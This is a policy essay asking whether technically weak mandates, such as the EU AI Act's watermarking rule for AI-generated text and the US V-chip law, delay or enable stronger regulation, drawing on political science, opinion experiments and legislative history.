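# Do Technically Weak AI Mandates Delay or Pave the Way for Effective Regulation?

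## What is a technically weak mandate, and how could it help or hinder later law?

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies whose AI systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, added a watermark to the text its new models write in order to comply with the Act. The watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, which a detector with the right key can recognise. Anthropic also warns users, in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation may remove the mark, so anyone who wants to pass off machine writing as their own can have it reworded first.

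People who want strict rules for AI disagree about whether to welcome a law like this. Some see it as a start, because companies build detectors, officials learn how the technology behaves, and the next law can require more. Others expect it to reduce the pressure for further action, because a government that has done something about a problem finds it easier to do nothing more. AI policy advocates have much the same argument about laws that require developers to publish safety plans. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, think the watermark may become either a trusted way to establish where content came from or an "empty compliance ritual", depending on whether institutions able to check the companies' claims are in place in time.

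The disagreement is older than AI. Governments have often responded to public concern with cheap technical fixes. The V-chip let parents block television programmes. The Clipper chip would have encrypted telephone calls while giving the US government a way to decrypt them. Cookie banners ask web users for consent to tracking, and warning labels tell buyers about a product's risks.

### Four kinds of weakness

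A technically weak mandate is a legal requirement whose prescribed technology cannot, as specified or as used, achieve the law's stated aim. The same technology can therefore be weak under one law and adequate under another. A watermark would work reasonably well if the aim were only to inform curious readers about unaltered text. But the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, lists fraud, impersonation and manipulation at scale among the relevant risks, and fraudsters have a strong incentive to reword text to avoid detection. Claude's watermark builds on SynthID, a method from Google DeepMind, which wrote in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) that the technique does not directly stop motivated adversaries but can make misuse harder. Weakness is therefore a matter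 of degree, and a mandate that falls short of its aim may still do some good.

One reason a mandate can fall short is that the technique it requires fails even when the company complies in full. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) state in *Watermarking* that strong watermarking of text is impossible against a person who adapts the attack to the mark, and that ordinary edits also weaken the signal. In a very small test, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, found that a SynthID detector recognised four of five original texts and none of the ten paraphrases and summaries made from them. The lawmakers knew of the problem. Article 50 requires robustness only "as far as this is technically feasible", and the Code asks for watermarks in free-form text of more than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) while accepting that they may be less reliable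 there than in very long text.

A technique can also work wherever it is used and still be easy to avoid. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's watermarking focused on images and audio more than on text, so a writer who disliked the mark could have switched products. Even within Anthropic's own range, several older Claude models may not reliably mark their text when a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks its words. Closing these gaps would require wider coverage rather than a better watermark.

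A mandate can also be weak because nobody uses the marks it requires. A mark has an effect only if somebody looks for it, and most readers of Claude's text cannot. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and news media, plus some business customers. The Code allows companies to restrict access in this way to compensate for the lower reliability of marks in free-form text, so the marks' technical weakness has also limited their use.

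Finally, a mandate can be weak because nobody enforces it. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday point out that neither the AI Act nor California's similar law, SB 942, sets a numerical threshold for robustness. Without one, an authority will struggle to prove a breach. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the Code lets companies rely on their own documented tests, subject to review by the national authorities that police product rules. The law has been in operation for four months, and nobody knows yet how closely those authorities will look.

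A law that fails because it isn't enforced could become a strong one without new legislation, given a budget and willing officials. But more funding won't fix a law whose technique doesn't work against the people it targets. That law needs a different technique or a different kind of rule.

### Edelman on symbolic politics

Murray Edelman, an American political scientist, gave the classic account of how an ineffective law can reduce demand for an effective one. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), he asked why groups with a stake in business regulation so often stay quiet. He distinguished an interest in resources, meaning goods or the freedom to act, from an interest in symbols that suggest a threat is being suppressed. Legislators can satisfy the wish for reassurance while leaving the distribution of resources roughly unchanged.

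Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, later described when this happens. The issue has to be ambiguous enough that ordinary people cannot tell whether a policy protects them, and it has to make many of them anxious. They are then eager to believe that a well-publicised measure works. Residents who ask for a traffic light, by contrast, can see whether they got one. Edelman's examples of symbolic policy include pollution laws that come without the money or the will to enforce them against influential polluters, and public utility commissions that approve the price rises consumers fear. Such policies do not require deceit, and Edelman thought the most powerful political symbols come from people who believe in them.

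Symbolic regulation, then, signals concern about a problem but changes little of the conduct behind it. It overlaps with the technically weak mandate, but a symbolic rule may involve no technology, and a technically weak one may reassure nobody. The Claude watermark, for example, did little to reassure Claude's users. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday report that within days of the announcement, thousands of people were arguing about it online, and that a tool said to remove the watermark collected more than ten thousand endorsements on the software site GitHub in a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. But the announcement may have reassured a different group, the people who worry about being fooled by machine-written text.

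Edelman could cite decades of studies by economists and political scientists to show that regulatory agencies offered consumers little protection. But the claim that matters most here is that consumers would have demanded more if the agencies had not existed, and for that he offered a plausible thought experiment rather than evidence. He imagined the protests that would follow if gas and electricity companies raised their prices every year or two with no pretence of supervision. He also remarked that politicians still win votes by promising to strengthen such agencies, which fits poorly with the idea that the agencies have quieted public demand for protection.

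### Three effects and their traces

A weak law may build capacity for later regulation by leaving regulators with staff, data, technical standards, legal categories and enforcement experience that they would otherwise lack. Writers on climate policy have developed this idea furthest, under the name "policy sequencing". In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, Pahle, Flachsland and colleagues argue that well-chosen early policies can gradually lower the barriers to strict measures, using examples from Germany and California.

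If capacity building is at work, the stronger law should reuse the earlier law's definitions or test methods, rely on its data, or employ the people who ran it. Under the EU's Code, signatories must make their watermark detectors work with one another's by February 2, 2027, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains, and the European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years. If a revised Code based its pass marks on tests done under the present one, that would be a clear case of capacity building. A strict law that reused nothing from the earlier one would not be evidence of capacity building, even if it followed soon after.

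Crowding out occurs when a weak rule that exists or has been proposed reduces public or political demand for a stronger one. Evidence of it would be a stronger proposal that had real backing before the weak rule appeared and lost sponsors, money or public support afterwards. That evidence is stronger if legislators are on record giving the weak measure as their reason for withdrawing support. Researchers can also look for the effect in opinion experiments by telling only some respondents about a weak measure and then asking everyone about a strong one.

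The weaker measure does not have to be a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that voluntarily restrain themselves so that consumers, who find political action costly, will not pursue it. The paper's data on toxic chemicals fit the model. A greater threat of regulation, measured by growth in the membership of conservation groups, led companies to release less, so the public got cleaner air or water. Evidence that a weak measure displaced a strong one therefore does not show that anybody was worse off unless we also know how much the weak measure achieved.

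A weak law can also block a stronger one without changing anyone's mind, through preemption, in which a higher-level law prevents lower-level governments from making their own, often stricter, rules. Those governments can still go further if the law sets a minimum standard (a "floor"), but not if it sets a maximum (a "ceiling").

Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that a rule gives to companies that are already large or already built around it. Where a rule has this effect, one would expect compliance costs to weigh more heavily on small companies, market share to move to large ones after the rule takes effect, and established companies to defend the rule when legislators propose to replace it. The effect on later law is hard to predict, because a company that has paid for one method of compliance has a reason to resist a different method but may welcome a stricter version of the same one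 if its smaller rivals cannot afford it.

A single law can do all of these things at once, so it helps to have a way to weigh them against each other.

### When do supporters keep campaigning?

Suppose that supporters of a strong rule are deciding whether to campaign for it. Let p be their chance of winning, Bs the benefit they believe the strong rule would bring, Bw the benefit they believe the weak rule brings, and k the cost of the campaign. If they stay at home they have Bw. If they campaign, they get Bs with probability p, keep Bw with probability 1 − p, and pay k either way. Campaigning is worthwhile when

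p·Bs + (1 − p)·Bw − k > Bw, which simplifies to p(Bs − Bw) > k.

The numbers that follow are invented. Take p = 0.2, Bs = 100 and k = 15.

| Situation | p | Bw | p(Bs − Bw) | Do they campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weak law | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| Weak law, believed to deliver 40 | 0.2 | 40 | 12 | No |
| Same belief, and the law has built capacity | 0.3 | 40 | 18 | Yes |

The weak law stops the campaign because supporters now have less to gain. With these figures, any believed benefit above 25 is enough to stop it. Capacity restarts the campaign by improving the odds, perhaps because officials can now show that a strict rule is workable. But the supporters' expected gain from campaigning is 18, still below the 20 they had before the weak law passed. They would be more motivated than before only if p rose above one third. Capacity building and crowding out can both be real, and the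 net effect depends on which is larger.

The formula depends on supporters' beliefs, which can be wrong. Suppose they stop campaigning because they believe the weak law delivers 40, when it really delivers 5. If they had known this, they would have seen an expected gain of 0.2 × 95 = 19 and carried on, so they stopped by mistake. Edelman describes this case. If the law really does deliver 40, they stopped for a good reason, because they got a fair part of what they wanted without a fight, but an outside observer could not tell this case from the first.

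A weak law's public failure could also revive the campaign by bringing belief in that law back down to 5. But people who watch a watermark fail may conclude that regulation of this sort never works. If their estimate of the strong rule drops to 70 at the same time, the expected gain is 0.2 × (70 − 5) = 13, and they don't campaign.

Entrenchment affects p, which falls if established companies fight the stronger rule and rises if they back it. A ceiling pushes p close to zero for lower-level governments. The model leaves out a lot, most obviously that opponents of the strong rule may offer the weak one deliberately because they have made the same calculation. The model helps separate these effects, but nobody can observe p or Bs directly, and it can't predict anything until someone measures its terms.

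### Cause and counterfactual

If a country passes a weak law and then a strict one four years later, the first did not necessarily lead to the second. Growing public concern could have produced both, with the weak law contributing nothing or even delaying the strict one by a year or two. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing. This is better evidence that the order is common than a handful of hand-picked examples, but it does not establish that the early policies brought about the later ones, since governments facing steadily rising concern would probably take the easy measures first anyway.

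It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. When a weak law stands alone for twenty years, critics blame it for the lack of a stronger one, though a stronger one may never have had the votes to pass. Judging the weak law's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it, which we cannot observe.

The choice of cases adds to the problem. The V-chip, the Clipper chip and the cookie banner are famous partly because they disappointed people, so they aren't a random sample of weak mandates. A weak rule that was replaced by a strict one within three years attracts little notice, and anyone who remembers it thinks of it as the strict rule's first draft. A collection of notorious weak mandates therefore probably exaggerates how often such laws last. Cases picked by people who believe in gradual progress will tend to understate it.

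Three questions, asked of every case, give some protection against these errors. The first is what stronger rule had been proposed. Only a proposal that somebody had drafted or sponsored counts, because any law looks like an obstacle beside an ideal one. For the EU's marking rules, the stronger alternative was a more demanding Code, not a watermark that nobody can remove, which was never available. The Code's second draft, of March 2026, made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for audio, images and video, but the final version, as Freshfields notes, made it one of several options.

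Judging whether a weak law blocked a stronger rule requires knowing what happened to the stronger rule and when. It may have passed later, died in committee or been proposed again in another jurisdiction. If it was already failing before the weak law appeared, the weak law cannot have caused its failure.

To judge what the weak law contributed, researchers need specific evidence, such as whether the later statute copied one of its definitions, whether a sponsor withdrew and gave the weak law as the reason, or whether a neighbouring state without such a law went further. Sometimes the weak law will have contributed nothing either way.

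## Does a weak measure reduce demand for a stronger one?

Most opinion experiments on crowding out concern the environment. Several found large effects, while others found nothing or even the reverse.

### A carbon tax and a green default

In 2019 a team of American researchers published six experiments on whether a weak policy reduces support for a stronger one, most of them about two climate policies. The strong policy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. The weak one, a "green default", would require large electricity companies to enrol customers automatically in a renewable energy plan, which customers could then leave. In the first experiment, 201 people imagined themselves as policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them adopted it. The other half could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither, and only 55% of them chose the tax, with or without the default.

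The table gives the carbon tax results across the series. In the last three rows, all participants considered both policies, and the researchers varied which came first.

| Comparison | People | Support for tax alone, or considered first | Support for tax with default on offer, or considered second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Replication | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Replication stressing the tax's cost | 399 | 46% | 38% |
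| Cost stressed, new sample | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Cost stressed, default for pensions instead of energy | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Order varied, policy-school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Order varied, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Each of the drops of about eight points in the two replications could be chance. Pooled, the environmental experiments gave an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but hard to attribute to chance. In the pension row, a default pension plan did not reduce support for the carbon tax, which rules out the explanation that people dislike adopting two policies at once. But support for a stronger pension measure, expanding Social Security (the US state pension), fell from 59% to 41% when people considered the pension default first.

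The alumni came from a public policy school, and more than half had worked on public policy. Edelman expected symbolic measures to reassure people who cannot judge a policy for themselves. The alumni had the training to judge, but they still rated the green default slightly more effective than the tax.

In the final experiment, the researchers told one group that the default would have a small total effect and that most carbon emissions come from other sources. Support for the tax in that group was 72%, against 60% among people who considered the default first without this information. Support for the default was similar, at 79% with the information and 82% without it. Explaining that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well. So telling people how little a weak measure will do may protect demand for a strong one without much reducing support for the weak one.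 But this rests on a single experiment, in which the original crowding-out effect was of borderline statistical significance, and governments seldom publicise the limits of a weak law they have just passed.

### When companies act first

Companies can supply a weak measure themselves. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory of self-regulation, companies first choose how far to restrain themselves. Consumers then decide whether organising to demand a law is worth the expense, and the government sets a standard only if they organise. Anticipating this, companies do just enough to keep consumers from organising. Under some conditions this leaves nobody worse off, because consumers could still have campaigned but preferred not to, and both sides avoid the expense of a political fight. That result depends on consumers being able to tell how much the companies have done. Companies also join voluntary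 schemes for reasons other than preventing regulation. The US government's voluntary climate programmes attracted companies when no serious regulation was in prospect, by offering modest benefits such as information about other companies' projects.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the theory on people who demand or make environmental rules. They asked these people whether the government should adopt a strict rule, then described voluntary action by companies and asked again. For bluefin tuna, the strict rule was a ban on sales. In the voluntary action, either all or half of the industry would stop fishing in 40% ("deep") or 20% ("shallow") of the tuna's waters. For genetically modified food, another of the six issues, the alternative to a ban was labelling.

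The activists were 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, a US bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition. The first sample of officials included 923 people. The table shows how much support for the strict rule changed on a 100-point scale, using only the first scenario each person saw.

| Group | Whole industry, deep | Whole industry, shallow | Half the industry, deep | Half the industry, shallow |
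|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon supporters | −20 | −15 | −6 | −4 |
| Petition signers | −20 | −12 | −3 | −1 |
| Officials | −12 | −8 | −2 | −1 |

If people subtracted what the companies had achieved from what remained to be done, deep programmes would reduce support for the strict rule more than shallow ones would. Among activists they did, by five to eight points when the whole industry joined. But the public wanted less regulation after either kind and did not distinguish between them. Malhotra and colleagues first found this in a sample of 1,708 adults, then again in two 2018 experiments with about 2,000 people each. The public's reaction fits Edelman's account of reassurance better than the theory, in which consumers are well informed.

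The share of companies taking part mattered more than how much each one did. In a second sample of 608 officials, support for the strict rule fell by 4 points when half the companies took part, 8 points when 95% did and 14 points when all of them did. Even a few companies staying out seems to preserve much of the support for legislation. A mandate covers every company, so a weak one might reduce demand for a strict rule more than a voluntary scheme with partial participation does. However, the survey questions stressed that companies were acting voluntarily, so officials may partly have been rewarding goodwill, which they would not do if the law required the same action.

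Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, reached an apparently opposite result. In two studies, announced changes in corporate practice could raise public support for legislation, though the effect varied with people's politics. One explanation they considered is that a company's announcement alerts people to a problem they had not thought needed a law.

The two findings may be compatible because the studies asked about different kinds of laws. Dana and Nadler asked about legislation requiring practices that companies had already adopted, such as a law requiring cage-free farming after egg companies had gone cage-free. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules that went well beyond what companies were doing. Once companies have adopted a practice, people may be glad to write it into law but less interested in going further. If so, voluntary watermarking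 would increase support for a law requiring watermarks and reduce support for a stricter proposal.

Psychologists have studied a related pattern, the "foot in the door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to grant a larger one. The evidence is mixed, and it concerns what individuals will do when asked, which is quite different from what they want governments to require.

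### Individual and systemic solutions

*The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) makes the broadest case that small fixes get in the way of large ones. Loewenstein also helped run the carbon-tax experiments. An "i-frame" policy, such as a calorie label, helps individuals choose better under the existing rules. An "s-frame" policy changes the rules, for instance by taxing sugar or regulating what goes into food. Chater and Loewenstein argue that i-frame policies crowd out s-frame ones by using up researchers' and officials' limited time and money, and by giving voters and politicians a cheaper alternative to reform. They also argue that companies that benefit from the status quo promote individual solutions in public while lobbying against systemic ones in private. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

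Technically weak mandates often fall on both sides of this division. The laws behind the V-chip and the cookie banner bound companies but left parents to block programmes and web users to refuse cookies. The argument is therefore relevant here, although it is mainly aimed at behavioural science rather than legislation.

In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues proposed that individual and systemic solutions compete for attention. Across five experiments on climate, finance and health, people who had read about individual solutions went on to suggest more of them and held individuals more responsible than governments. They also rated systemic policies as less effective than people who had read about systemic solutions did.

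Critics questioned both the evidence and the practical advice. *The real world of policymaking*, one of the commentaries on the article, objected that large reforms involve trade-offs and reasonable disagreement, and defended modest gains with a saying of government officials, "Better is good." Other commentators argued that chances for systemic reform are rare and that individual measures can prepare the ground for them. They also cited a meta-analysis that found no consistent spillover from one environmentally friendly behaviour to another. That finding addresses only part of the argument because it doesn't cover which laws people support.

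The most direct challenge came from Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*. They showed 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students ten climate policies each, with mostly individual solutions, mostly systemic ones or an equal mix. In a second experiment, about 625 members of the Australian public saw only individual solutions, saw only systemic ones or took a science quiz. Support for systemic policies was much the same in every group, as were beliefs about the government's responsibility and the need for systemic change.

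These null results are stronger evidence that crowding out is not universal than that it never happens. With about 100 people per group, the first experiment could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more in each country. The second could detect effects of nearly 0.3, about the average in the carbon-tax series, so both could have missed a smaller effect. Participants also rated how effective a mixed list of policies would be and later stated their support for others, whereas the carbon-tax experiments presented the default as a specific remedy for the same problem and asked for a decision.

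The effect of a small step also seems to depend on how people interpret it. In earlier research that Ghasemi and colleagues review, Japanese participants who completed a checklist of their energy-saving habits became less supportive of a higher carbon tax. In another experiment, recalling past green behaviour at first lowered support for a carbon tax, but the effect disappeared and even reversed when people considered how that behaviour fitted their values. A weak measure may therefore reduce demand for a stronger one when people see it as progress already made, but increase demand when they see it as an expression of their values.

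### Opinion on AI rules

Experiments of this kind on AI policy are hard to find. The closest thing is a poll of 1,007 likely US voters in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In that poll, 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, but support for a ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails.

The 19-point fall closely resembles the carbon-tax results, but the guardrails were not a weak measure, since they covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and worker retraining. Respondents also had to pick one option, so any attractive compromise would have drawn support from the ban. Many who switched had probably wanted rules all along and had chosen the ban only because the other option offered none. The institute is an advocacy group that used an opt-in online panel, and its report does not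 mention assigning the questions at random.

In the same poll, 65% of voters supported a formal review of AI models before release, and 65% chose required review when the alternative was voluntary review. The questions were worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a voluntary option draws many people away from a mandatory one.

One reason may be that Americans don't trust the companies. In a poll of 1,690 US adults, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that only 9% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were primarily designed to protect the public. This distrust should make the strategy that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett describe less effective. It would do less to reduce the effect of a weak law, which carries the government's authority instead of the company's.

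Attitudes elsewhere vary more. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people chose between packages of regulatory features. On average, they preferred government authority to private authority, but Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation, and respondents in India and South Africa showed no significant preference.

The link between trust in industry and demand for regulation is also unsettled. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found in most of its statistical models that people with more trust in the industry wanted less regulation, whether soft or strong. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant relationship between trust in technology firms and support for regulation.

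What a rule covers may matter as much as the country. The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* reports that, in a 2024 survey of eight countries, most people wanted online platforms rather than governments to be responsible for what appears on them. Labelling AI-generated content is partly that kind of responsibility. A modest labelling scheme might therefore satisfy people who would reject a company's promise to test its own models for dangerous abilities.

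### From survey answers to laws

The carbon-tax experiments apply fairly well to weak mandates because the green default was itself a legal duty on electricity companies. They support the claim that people who see a cheap measure as a remedy for the same problem, and overrate it, become less willing to back a costly one, often by 10 to 20 points. A drop of that size can decide a close vote, though a majority still supported the tax in the first experiment.

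All of these studies measure opinion within minutes of describing a policy. A real law stays in force for years, during which people may forget it or watch it fail. Experience can change opinion in either direction, and a survey about a hypothetical default cannot measure that change. In a laboratory market, participants who had opposed a congestion charge came to support it after experiencing its effects.

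These findings are even harder to apply to legislatures. Malhotra and colleagues did survey officials, but fewer than one in ten of those invited completed either survey, and at least three quarters of those who did worked in local government. Officials also answered alone, whereas legislators bargain. A party leader may offer a weak bill to avoid a strong one, or a sponsor may accept the weak bill because the strong one lacks the votes. Such bargaining can kill a strict bill even while public support for it holds steady. If a determined group keeps pressing, a strict bill can also pass after public support has fallen.

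## Did the V-chip take the place of stronger television rules?

The V-chip is a circuit in a television set that lets parents block programmes by their ratings. Nine US senators put in writing what they would refrain from doing in return for a better version of it, which is a kind of bargaining that opinion surveys miss.

### Ratings and thresholds

A network or station attaches a rating to a programme as a code in the television signal. The V-chip works only if somebody turns it on. The set then reads the code and compares it with a limit that a parent has chosen and locked with a password. *Joint Comments* (2026), by the Motion Picture Association, NAB and NCTA, which are trade groups for studios, broadcasters and cable companies, describes this limit as a threshold. A parent who blocks TV-PG ("parental guidance suggested") also blocks the stricter ratings TV-14 and TV-MA. Letters for violence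 (V), sex (S), coarse language (L) and suggestive dialogue (D) allow finer choices, such as blocking only the violent TV-14 programmes.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required manufacturers to install the V-chip but left the ratings to the television industry. The industry had a year to produce a system acceptable to the broadcasting regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). If it failed, the FCC had to appoint a committee to recommend one, but even then nobody had to rate any programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011), ratings based only on age appeared in January 1997, the industry added letters describing content that October, and the FCC approved the revised system in March 1998. From January 2000, every new set with a screen of 13 inches or more had to contain the chip.

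The V-chip can block programs only by using the information in their ratings. News, sport and advertisements carry no rating, and NBC declined to use the content letters. The U.S. Senate's *Children's Protection from Violent Programming Act* (1999), as amended in 2000, cited a finding that 79% of violent programming had no specific rating for violence.

### Few parents turned it on

Before the V-chip went on sale, most parents expected to use it. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents, Children and the Television Ratings System* (1998), 65% said they would block programmes if they had one, and 77% said so in another Kaiser poll a year later. According to Kaiser's *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence*, 40% of parents owned a set with a V-chip in 2001, but 53% of those owners did not know it. Only 17% of owners, or 7% of all parents, were using it. Lack of awareness partly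 explains the low use, but only 36% of owners who knew they had the chip had programmed it.

The table combines the two Kaiser surveys with the foundation's 2004 results, as UPI reported them.

| Share of parents who | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the V-chip | Not yet on sale | 7% | 15% |
| Used the ratings | 54% | 56% | 50% |
| Were highly concerned about sexual content | 67% | 63% | 60% |
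| Were highly concerned about violent content | 62% | 59% | 53% |
| Favoured new limits on early-evening television | No figure | 48% | 63% |

About half of parents used the ratings, which they could read on the screen or in programme listings without setting anything up. The ratings the law brought about therefore reached far more families than the V-chip it required, although few parents understood all of them. In 2001 only 5% of parents knew what the letter D meant.

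Surveys cannot separate parents who do not want to block programmes from parents who cannot work the menus. Jordan and Woodard (2003), in *Parents' Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children's Television Use*, came closer to doing so by giving televisions with V-chips to 110 Philadelphia families with children aged 7 to 10. After a year, 77 families (70%) had never used the chip, 24 had tried it but did not have it on, and nine (8%) had it running. Over a third of the families said their television could not block programmes by rating, although the researchers had told them it could. Programming the chip meant going through at least five menus, and several parents missed the last step, setting a password, without which the other settings had no effect.

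The researchers had taught 58 of the mothers how to use the chip and what the ratings meant. In that group, 36% of families tried it, compared with 23% of the others. Jordan and Woodard call this difference significant, but the groups were so small that it could be due to chance. Doing the work for parents seems to have helped more. In a follow-up, researchers programmed the chip for 28 families and asked them to leave it on for a month. The mothers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, and 16 of them said they would be very likely to keep using it. So a set sold with blocking already switched on might have had many more users. It still would not have stopped a determined child, since the average family had four televisions. About a third of the families who never tried the chip said they didn't need it.

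### The 1997 bargain

In 1993, three years before the V-chip law, Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina proposed a stronger rule, which would have banned violent programmes during the hours when many children watch and so pushed them into the late evening. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Children's Protection from Violent Programming Act* (1997), the Attorney General testified that the bill was constitutional, but the industry asked for time to try warning labels, and the bill went no further at the time. The committee approved it 16 to 1 in 1995, but some senators placed holds on it, so it had already stalled before the V-chip became law, and it never reached the full Senate.

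Stronger rules looked more likely in the spring of 1997, when the industry's age-only ratings were under attack. Only 26 of more than 800 comments to the FCC approved of them. In early May, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Senate committee approves bill requiring stronger TV ratings* (1997), the committee voted 19–1 for a new version of the bill, which banned violent programmes during children's viewing hours only if they lacked a violence rating that the V-chip could read. Broadcasters could avoid the ban by adding that rating, so the threat of a ban now served to support the V-chip.

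The threat worked, but the industry wanted a moratorium on new laws in return. In the Los Angeles Times' *TV Ratings Talks Could Unravel*, executives warned that refusing one could be a "deal-breaker". On July 8, nine senators, including both party leaders, signed a letter calling for "a substantial period of governmental forbearance" on television ratings, content and scheduling. Two days later, the industry agreed to add the content letters to its ratings. The Associated Press' *'Family Hour' Plan A Victim Of Ratings Deal* reported the exchange and similar assurances from key members of the House.

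Campaigners also gave something up. The National PTA, which represents parents and teachers, and the American Psychological Association had both supported restricting violent programmes to late hours, but they now signed a statement asking that new legislation not impede the ratings system. In remarks published by the White House (1997) that month, Vice President Al Gore announced that "America's parents have won back their living room". The first V-chip set was still two years from going on sale, which makes his announcement a very good example of Edelman's symbolic reassurance.

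Hollings tried again in May 1999, after the Columbine school shooting. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Violent and Repeat Juvenile Offender Accountability and Rehabilitation Act of 1999* (1999), Senators Patrick Leahy and Orrin Hatch, who had signed the 1997 letter, said their commitment obliged them to oppose the ban. Christopher Dodd, who had not signed, also wanted to honour the agreement. Leahy and Dodd cited the poll in which 77% of parents said they would use a V-chip. The Senate rejected the ban 60–39, according to Next TV's *Experts*.

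This is direct evidence of crowding out, since legislators named the weak measure as their reason for voting down the strong one. But it doesn't show that the ban would otherwise have passed. Seven of the nine signatories were still in the Senate. If all seven had voted against the ban and then switched sides, it would still have lost, 53–46. Opponents also doubted that the ban was constitutional, and pointed out that satellite companies sent the same signal to every time zone, so a programme shown late in New York would reach California in the early evening.

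Hollings thought the leaders' signatures had mattered most, because they showed the outside groups that this was all they were going to get. If he was right, the PTA and the psychologists may have given up on the ban because they thought it had no chance. Even Byron Dorgan, who had introduced the first V-chip bill in the Senate, backed the ban and said the two measures complemented each other.

The promise seems to have lost its effect within a few years. In 2004 the Senate, which still included seven of the signatories, unanimously adopted a Hollings measure. Next TV's *Senate OKs Hollings TV-Violence Bill* reported that it would have let the FCC ban violent programmes during children's viewing hours if blocking technology was failing. But the Senate had attached the measure to a defence spending bill, and Next TV's *Violence Regulations vs. Free Speech* reported that autumn that it had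 been stripped out and appeared dead.

Parents had not become complacent. Support for new limits on early-evening television rose from 48% in 2001 to 63% in 2004, while use of the V-chip doubled, and support was 66% in 2007. The rise has other possible explanations. A Super Bowl half-time show had made indecency a national issue in 2004, and Kaiser's interviewers read parents the arguments on both sides that year, which they may not have done in 2001. Nobody knows how many parents would have wanted new limits if the V-chip had never existed, but a majority of almost two to one is hard to reconcile with the idea that the chip had satisfied them. The ratings don't seem to have calmed parents when they were introduced either, since the share who worried "a great deal" about television violence rose from 39% in 1996 to 62% in 1998.

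### How a blocking tool can defeat a ban in court

A weak tool can also give courts a reason to strike down a strong rule. Under the First Amendment, a US law that restricts speech because of its content must usually pass "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive alternative would serve it as well. A blocking tool is an obvious less restrictive alternative, because it lets one household block a programme that its neighbours can still watch.

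The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000). Another part of the 1996 Act required cable operators to scramble sexually explicit channels completely or show them only late at night. The Act also let any household ask its cable company to block a channel. Fewer than one subscriber in 200 had done so, which the government took as proof that voluntary blocking did not work. The Court disagreed, 5–4, saying that parents might not have known about the option or thought they had a problem, and that the government had not shown that well-publicised blocking would fail. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), another 5–4 majority kept a law against online material harmful to minors from taking effect, partly because filtering software restricted less speech and might work better.

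Low use of the V-chip would therefore not have been enough to save a ban on violent programmes. Congress seems to have seen this difficulty even before *Playboy*. In its 1997 report, the Commerce Committee defended limiting the hours of violent programmes as the least restrictive means only where the V-chip could not block them for their violence. Hollings's 1999 bill restricted hours outright, but by October 2000, five months after *Playboy*, the committee had rewritten it to cover programmes that the chip could not block for violence. The new version extended the restriction to other violent programmes only if the FCC found the ratings and the chip insufficiently effective.

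It is less clear that the V-chip *law* was to blame. A court can strike down a ban because Congress could have adopted a less restrictive measure instead. If Congress had never required the V-chip, opponents of a late-hours rule could still have proposed it as the alternative. The law made their argument more concrete, but they might have won without it.

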